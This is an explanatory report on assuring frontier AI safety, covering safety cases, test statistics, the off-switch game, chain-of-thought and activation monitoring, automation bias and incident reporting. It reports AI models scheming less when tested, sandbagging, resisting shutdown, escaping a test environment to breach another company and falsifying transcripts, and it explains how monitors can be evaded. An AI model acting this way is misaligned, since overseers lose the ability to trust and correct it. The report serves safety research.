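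People often leave out the argument connecting evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument in between. Even if a model fails every hacking task in a test, someone still has to explain why those failures mean it could not carry out an attack that the test did not include.

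### What clean tests can prove

Much of the evidence about AI models comes from tests, and a short calculation shows how much a clean set of results can prove. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials drawn from real use, and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, the developer looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

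(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

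A model that passes 10,000 trials may be much safer than the bound, but the trials cannot show that it is. Whether 300,000 failures in a billion uses would matter depends on what a failure does. That many clumsy summaries would be tolerable, but not that many destroyed medical records.

Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of a given type, which they usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing such a low failure rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Aircraft makers therefore have to rely mostly on other evidence, such as their knowledge of how each part works and proof that no single fault can bring the aircraft down.

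Even the 3/*n* bound is too optimistic if the trials are not independent. Ten thousand prompts covering 100 situations, each worded in 100 ways, may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. The trials also have to resemble real use, which is difficult if customers keep finding new uses for the model. Attackers make this even harder by searching for the one request in a million that gets past a safeguard and then sharing it, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against them.

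If the developer retrains the model to correct a failure, the count of trials has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different model. Repeating the same tests is not enough, since the developer may have trained the model to pass them without correcting the wider problem.

### Tests that a model recognises

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves in the same way in tests and in real use. Suppose instead that a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test. It recognises a share *r* of the tests, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it fails at rate *p* in real use, it fails at only *p*(1 − *r*) in tests, so the bound becomes:

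*p* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

After 10,000 clean trials, a model that recognises 90 per cent of tests could still fail in up to 3 of every 1,000 real uses. If it recognises 99 per cent, that limit rises to 3 in 100. If it recognises every test, the clean results put no limit on its failure rate. The developer does not know the share of tests the model recognises, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal it.

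There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research studied *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Feakins and colleagues cite the two organisations' finding that a training method could cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. But OpenAI and Apollo also found that models schemed less when they realised they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

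In the limitations of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The same problem was METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Developers can make tests harder to recognise, for example by building them from records of real work, but a more capable model may be better at spotting the remaining differences between tests and real use.

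Tests of what a model can do have a related weakness, because a model may deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call *sandbagging*. But a model that truly lacks an ability also lacks it in real use, whether or not it knows it is being tested. Convincing evidence that a model can't do something is therefore more reliable than a record of good behaviour.

### Safe by testing or safe by design

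Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In most AI safety cases, developers argue that a model is safe to release because they tested it near the end of development and found no serious problem. In other industries, a safety case covers engineers' decisions from the first design until the system leaves service. Aircraft are safe to fly because of those decisions, and a test such as hitting a propeller with a bird is only one step among many.

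Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. justify AI safety cases by pointing to the use of safety cases in other dangerous industries. Feakins et al. reply that this history doesn't support AI safety cases if AI developers leave out the methods those industries used.

A fuller outline of a safety case has one main claim, that a frontier model does not lead to a catastrophe. It covers the danger of a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction and the danger of a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. For each danger, the developer gives evidence from development, release and later use.

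For the weapons danger, the developer starts with the training data, but this is too large to clear of all dangerous material, so the developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. That training is imperfect too, so the developer teaches the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk then decides whether to do so. A *hazard log* records each danger and who must deal with it.

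This approach would make developers consider some dangers much earlier. For example, a new design might improve a model's performance but make its reasoning harder for people to read. A test at release could show how the finished model behaves, but by then the developer would have spent the money and have a strong reason to keep the design. A developer who started the case before training would have to address the loss of readable reasoning while still able to choose a different design.

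An obvious objection is that AI developers don't understand their design decisions well enough to use them as evidence of safety. A bridge engineer can calculate how much more weight a thicker beam will hold, but a developer that removes dangerous material from its training data usually has to test the finished model to find out how much difference that made. An argument from design therefore often depends on the same tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the older numerical methods may not work for frontier AI. Their example is an outline that uses evidence from existing research, and nobody has yet used it to judge a real model.

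Some of the hazards are also new. Traditional safety engineering deals mainly with accidents and leaves deliberate attacks to security specialists. Feakins and colleagues say safety engineers would find a "national security safety case" surprising. But a model that hides its goals would be a part of the system that acts like an attacker, so a useful safety case might have to cover both accidents and attacks.

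If risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, and human extinction counts as infinitely severe, then even a tiny chance of extinction makes the risk infinite, as Feakins and colleagues point out. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But even under this principle, no precaution that makes an infinite harm less likely can cost too much, so somebody still has to decide how much a small reduction in that likelihood is worth.

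### Lessons from critical systems

Bloomfield and Rushby have spent decades assessing systems such as aircraft controls, and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They say that accidents in modern aircraft happened because the safety requirements did not cover all the dangers, and that none happened because the makers failed to check that the aircraft met those requirements. Their examples include MCAS on the 737 MAX.

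AI developers struggle with both kinds of work because they do not fully understand their models or know where customers will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the people who build particular products have to do much of the hazard analysis, and ask which general claims about a model would help those people most.

American aviation divides the work similarly. Regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, and judge software only as part of a particular aircraft. By analogy, the hospital in the earlier example would need its own safety case for its records agent. The model's developer could contribute a claim about how often the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document, but the hospital would have to show what the agent could access if it did.

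Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against drawing the boundary of a system too narrowly. An AI service includes untrained members of the public, people who use it in unplanned ways, and the equipment that delivers updates. CrowdStrike's outage showed that an update can do widespread damage even when the earlier version worked. If faulty updates account for some of the risk that society is willing to accept from an AI service, the model itself has to be safer to keep the total within that limit.

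Bloomfield and Rushby found that the AI safety policies they examined relied on weak evidence such as *red teaming*, in which people attack a model to find its failures. The policies responded to those failures by adjusting the same model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They would rather surround the model with guards. Their criticism applies less well to Anthropic's August report, which describes monitoring, restricted environments for testing and programs that block some of a model's actions.

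Even a sound safety case can address the wrong danger. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI policies concentrate too much on malicious people using extremely powerful systems. They also worry about AI that is just good enough to replace workers but does their jobs badly. Such AI could harm many people without malice or unusual ability.

### Will companies write sound cases?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that writing a safety case could make researchers think less clearly, because people whose job is to argue that a model is safe tend to look for reasons to believe it. He prefers risk reports, in which a developer sets out the evidence and estimates the danger, however high it is.

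Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about dangers throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to the versions AI developers have adopted. But older industries have had the same problem. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people preparing its safety case had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Feakins and colleagues themselves call such documents "paper safety", the review's term.

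Greenblatt also doubts that companies could make a strong safety case for very capable AI. He considered a standard that would require a company to show that its total chance of causing an existential catastrophe was below about 0.25 per cent. He thought a company that built AI better than the best human experts within four years would have less than a 20 per cent chance of meeting this standard. The company would need to protect the model from hackers working for the most capable governments, and he thought no company was likely to manage that in that time.

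It would also need to rule out scheming. Greenblatt thought that even after seeing unusually favourable evidence, he might still put the chance that a model was scheming at about 3 per cent. Reaching 0.25 per cent would take a further twelvefold reduction, perhaps from safeguards that worked even against a scheming model. A model might well be safe even if nobody could show it. These numbers are one researcher's judgement, and people who start with a lower estimate of scheming would find the standard easier to meet.

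He did not expect a company to stop if it failed to make its safety case, because its competitors would carry on. He also did not think a relatively careful company should stop alone, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. If he is right, a safety case can help a company decide what to do but does little to restrain it.

Anthropic's policy no longer promises to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included this change in a list of criticisms of the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

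Outside reviewers cannot easily settle such disputes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies also don't usually make standard claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. A model may do well on a test of its behaviour because its training taught it how to score well on such tests. Until researchers agree on better methods, outside reviewers can more easily check whether a company followed its own policy than whether its model is safe.

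### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report is a detailed public example of such an assessment. In a practice report from October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

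Although it is a risk report, its section on misalignment is built much like a safety case. In plainer words, Anthropic makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they are hiding.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects everything they do.
4. Severe, undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some situations should do little harm.
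5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from undiscovered misalignment that affects everything.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It says each line of evidence makes this kind of misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if the lines of evidence fail for different reasons. But if the models tend to hide misalignment, tests of both the earlier models and the current ones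 could have missed it, which would be a common-cause failure.

Examining the training process also provides the kind of evidence the York researchers wanted. Anthropic gives this evidence less weight than the tests, concluding only that the training was "somewhat unlikely" to have caused the problem.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe from its July models low. They agreed mainly because the models had limited abilities, which Clymer and colleagues call an argument from inability. They put less weight on the arguments that Anthropic's safeguards would stop the models or that its training meant they would not try.

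The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm gets weaker as models become more capable. In the August report's part on AI that automates research, the models had already done so well on Anthropic's best tests that the results could no longer show what they were unable to do.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed. This is a serious weakness because an assessment is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably fail it.

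Passing an assessment is weak evidence that a model is safe if the assessment also clears most dangerous models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous and that an assessment clears 95 per cent of the safe ones. If it clears 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, a cleared model has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it clears 80 per cent of them, the chance is about 9 per cent, barely below the 10 per cent chance before the assessment.

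Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have found this defeater themselves. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had also recently found and disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons that it had missed for eleven months, and it revised its assessment of that danger for the worse. Any safety case that relied on those filters during that time would have used false evidence.

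Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas METR had much wider access for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say its comments did not change their conclusions.

In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but called several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

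In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged only after the release, including the results of METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

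## Can people still see and stop what an AI system is doing?

If nobody can show before release that a model is safe, somebody has to catch its mistakes afterwards. To do that, people must be able to observe what the system is doing and, separately, to halt it with something like the handle Wiener wanted in an automatic car.

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the breach, in which the company estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running at the time. A day's warning would probably have given the team enough time to switch the agents off.

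In a similar incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted against real people during a cyber test. AISI paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Would a machine leave its off-switch alone?

Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running until it has finished. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is his answer to some people's argument that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to value its own survival.

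*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has an incentive to keep its off-switch. The machine in the game is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the machine thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. The other choices are worth, on average:

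- acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- deferring to a person who judges perfectly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- deferring to a person who errs a fifth of the time: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2

The machine does better by deferring to a person because the person's decision contains information the machine lacks. Even a fallible person stops most of the bad actions and allows most of the good ones. But deferring helps less as the machine becomes more confident.

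| Machine's belief that the action is good | Act without asking | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to someone who errs a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A machine that is certain the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and only 8 from deferring to the fallible person, so it has no reason to defer. With these numbers, it does better by acting alone whenever it is more than about 89 per cent sure.

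Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the general rule as:

Δ = E[π(*U*)·*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here *U* is the value of the action, π(*U*) is the chance that the person allows it, and E means the average over the machine's beliefs. The machine has a reason to defer when Δ is above zero. They prove that Δ is never negative if the person always judges correctly. For the machine that is certain and the person who is fallible, Δ is 8 − 10 = −2.

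Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where an off-switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. But a machine can be certain and wrong. If it is sure that an action is worth +10 when the true value is −20, it will go ahead without giving the person, who would have stopped it four times out of five, a chance to intervene. Ryan Carey made a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), with examples in which a programmer's mistake about the machine's possible goals removes its reason to obey a shutdown command.

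Designers cannot solve this by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the machine learns what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what the person wants from that source, and then decide.

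Later versions of the game support the main result but make its limits clearer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that the machine has less reason to defer when it is too certain and knows that the person is irrational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first sends the machine a signal about their preferences. If the person is fallible, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not sufficient, since the machine in the table that is 90 per cent sure still bypasses the person. The signalling game also covers only one exchange. An agent that works with someone for months may become less uncertain about what they want, and so have less reason to defer.

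Frontier models differ from the machines in these games because their developers did not program them to maximise a person's benefit under uncertainty, so only experiments can show how they react to being stopped. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish simple tasks, in some cases despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated a similar setup the same year. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared, which suggests that conflicting instructions explained much of it.

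That is reassuring about the models' motives but less so about the off-switch, since real instructions are often unclear. A designer can put the switch outside the agent's reach so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on its cooperation. For example, the hospital's IT staff could cancel the records agent's password from an account the agent cannot use.

### Written reasoning as a feedback channel

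Many current models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. Each new step builds on what the model has already written. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out steps, at least part of any plan should appear in that text.

Developers typically use a second AI model to read an agent's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that if the monitor finds something worrying, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or ask a person to look. Reasoning is especially useful because it can come before the action, which lets the monitor react, in Ashby's terms, to the threat instead of the disaster. For example, an agent short of disk space might write that it will delete the hospital's old backups, which gives the monitor a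 chance to block the command.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers could easily lose it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adds that reading a model's reasoning can answer different questions, such as which steps it took and why it gave a particular answer. A hiring agent could write out a correct calculation of each applicant's experience without mentioning that an applicant's name had affected its choice.

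*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. This is the reverse of defence in depth, where one working safeguard is enough. If each condition independently held 90 per cent of the time, all five would hold together only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

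This feedback channel may be narrowing. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way.

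Models are also gaining control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI asked 13 models to follow instructions about the content or form of their reasoning, and none of the frontier models succeeded more than 15.4 per cent of the time. OpenAI called this good news, because a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot disguise it either. By December, AISI found that recent models were better at omitting something when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave the models explicit instructions, so its test did not measure how often they would do this unprompted.

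*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists some of the things that can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Penalising a model for reasoning that looks bad can teach it to write more innocently without behaving better. This can also happen by accident if the reasoning leaks into the material used for grading. Even if developers grade only the final answer, the training may change the reasoning too, because the same model produces both. Future models may also do more of their reasoning in a form other than text.

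Developers can avoid some of these mistakes, but improving a model may also make it harder to monitor, if a better model needs to write down less of its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

For AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and warned that several properties that oversight depends on were likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

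Visible reasoning is still worth preserving. Agents now take on days of work, much more than forty minutes of competition mathematics, so a long and complicated plan will probably still leave traces in the text. AISI also thinks that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Most customers cannot read that reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives them only summaries, and some of Anthropic's models leave the reasoning out by default. A hospital using one of these models can log what its agent does, but it mostly has to trust the developer to notice a worrying plan.

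### Reading what the model does not write

A model turns the words of a question into long lists of numbers, which researchers call *activations*, before it writes an answer. If more of its reasoning happens in these activations, monitors need a way to read them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic developed for this. The method starts with two copies of the model. One learns to describe a list of activations in ordinary words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so a useful description has to keep much of the information in the activations.

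Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found instances where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not write this down. This matters for any safety case that relies on clean test results.

But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code that reconstructs the numbers well but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that individual descriptions can contain false claims, so auditors should look for recurring themes and confirm them independently. It also warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking activations could make activations less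 reliable as evidence, just as penalising bad-looking reasoning can make written reasoning less reliable.

By December 2026, Anthropic was using tools of this kind to build monitors for models in use. In the interpretability team's update, Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

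Even an imperfect tool for reading a model's activations could add a lot to a monitor that reads text, because the two can fail for different reasons. Such a tool might have helped in the July incident at OpenAI. According to Henry, investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR judged that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Nobody reported examining the main model's activations, and the investigators could not run that model afterwards. Henry admits that the available tools struggle with agents doing long tasks, so examining the activations might not have revealed much.

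### Why a person who only watches may not step in

The human supervisor whom developers often describe as the final safeguard is a weak one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about factories and aircraft. Designers automated the tasks they understood and left the operator with whatever they could not automate. The operator then had to watch a machine that usually worked and take over when it failed.

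People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay proper attention to a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose skill through lack of practice, although they may need more skill than usual when the machine fails. If designers chose a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

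The Uber operator in Tempe was not paying attention, but more recent studies suggest that attentive people can also fail. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
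|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These radiologists examined every image, which is a closer check than most supervisors of AI agents make. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the experts gave the wrong grade more than half the time.

A better AI can make supervision worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment with 181 recruiters who assessed job applications. Those who had a high-quality AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those who had a poorer one. Some evidence also supports Bainbridge's point about lost skills. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). The study was not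 randomised, so something other than lost skill may have caused part of the fall.

Supervisors of AI agents also face too many alarms. Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe ones would produce nine real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take more than 80 hours a day. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real, so most people would start clicking "approve" without checking.

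One remedy is to sort alarms by severity. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, using categories adapted from the American military's system safety standard. The worst category stops automated processing at once, and the next requires a person to review the result before anyone relies on it. They tested the rules on an early-stage AI system for auditing company accounts, using artificial documents. The rules sent only 243 of about 10,500 findings to a person.

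That is a manageable number to review, but none of the findings could be identified as the errors the researchers had deliberately planted. A reviewer cannot act on dangers that are missing from the list. Faults in how the parts of the system fitted together had hidden the planted errors, and Boston and colleagues reasonably conclude that engineers should fix those faults first.

Supervision works better when people have something to do besides approving. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of its coding agent were more likely than new users to let it work without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. They may have learned to recognize when the agent needed checking. However, these users were programmers watching their own projects, who knew enough to spot a mistake and had a strong reason to care about it.

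### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

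These duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Examples include AI used for hiring, marking exams, judging whether someone can repay a loan, or keeping an electricity network safe, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general-purpose model does not become high-risk just because it is powerful. The hospital's agent for merging duplicate records would probably fall outside Article 14 unless it also influenced treatment, even though a bad merge could harm a patient.

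The duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 requires that a person be able to step in, but it sets no minimum for how often that person must succeed. A company could provide a clear screen, a stop button and a training course on automation bias, and its supervisors could still miss most of the errors. The company could test them as Dratsch and colleagues did, by planting wrong outputs among the real ones and counting how many the supervisors catch.

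## Do reports of AI failures reach those who can act on them?

A supervisor who catches a failure protects one organisation, but others stay exposed until somebody tells them. In autumn 1974, for example, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misread an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

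### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The FAA started a programme for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots did not want to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it still runs. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew can submit reports.

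NASA's analysts can phone the person who sent a report to ask questions. They then send back the part of the form that has the person's name and keep no copy. The FAA cannot use a report to punish its writer. If it learns of the mistake another way, it still waives the fine or suspension, as long as the mistake was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found the same pilot breaking a rule in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

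The analysts have received more than two million reports. Most analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, and at least two read each report. Reports come from every airline, so the analysts can notice when crews at several airlines have misread the same chart. They alert whoever can fix the problem, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer, and publish other reports without names in a newsletter and a searchable database.

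NASA cannot make anyone act on a warning. In November 2018, soon after the Lion Air crash, a 737 MAX captain reported to the system that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". A second MAX crashed the following March. The number of reports also can't show how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary and pilots have the most reason to report mistakes they expect the FAA to discover.

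A channel for reporting AI failures works only if people have less to lose by reporting than by keeping quiet, and if they can report near misses as well as injuries. The people who read the reports need to understand the technology and see cases from competing companies. Their findings must then reach someone who has the power to change the system and, preferably, is required to respond.

### What AI incident databases miss

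AI has no equivalent with the same protection. The best-known public collection of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and lists more than a thousand. Its editors take most of them from news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that uses software to search the news.

Both databases therefore reflect what journalists choose to cover. An insult in English from a famous chatbot is more likely to be recorded than a warehouse program's near-injury of a worker in Vietnam. Near misses seldom make the news. The databases also don't record how much people use each system, so they can't show whether incidents have grown faster than use. If incidents doubled in a year while use tripled, the systems might have become safer.

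No database can include a failure that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but had connected the models to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, because the search left out a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material to share with METR, so preparing to share records with an outside organisation helped uncover the incident.

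Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. People could never have read that many, but Claude may overlook the same problems when reviewing transcripts that it overlooked when producing them.

### What developers must report

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have begun to require developers to report some incidents.

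| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | National regulators | Little effect until the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
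| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious security breaches under the voluntary code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | In force since January 2026 |
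| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Most of these duties begin only after someone has been harmed. California, however, also requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. California also keeps the reports out of public-records requests and will publish anonymous summaries from 2027, which is closer to NASA's approach. But none of these laws gives an engineer who reports an honest mistake the protection a pilot gets.

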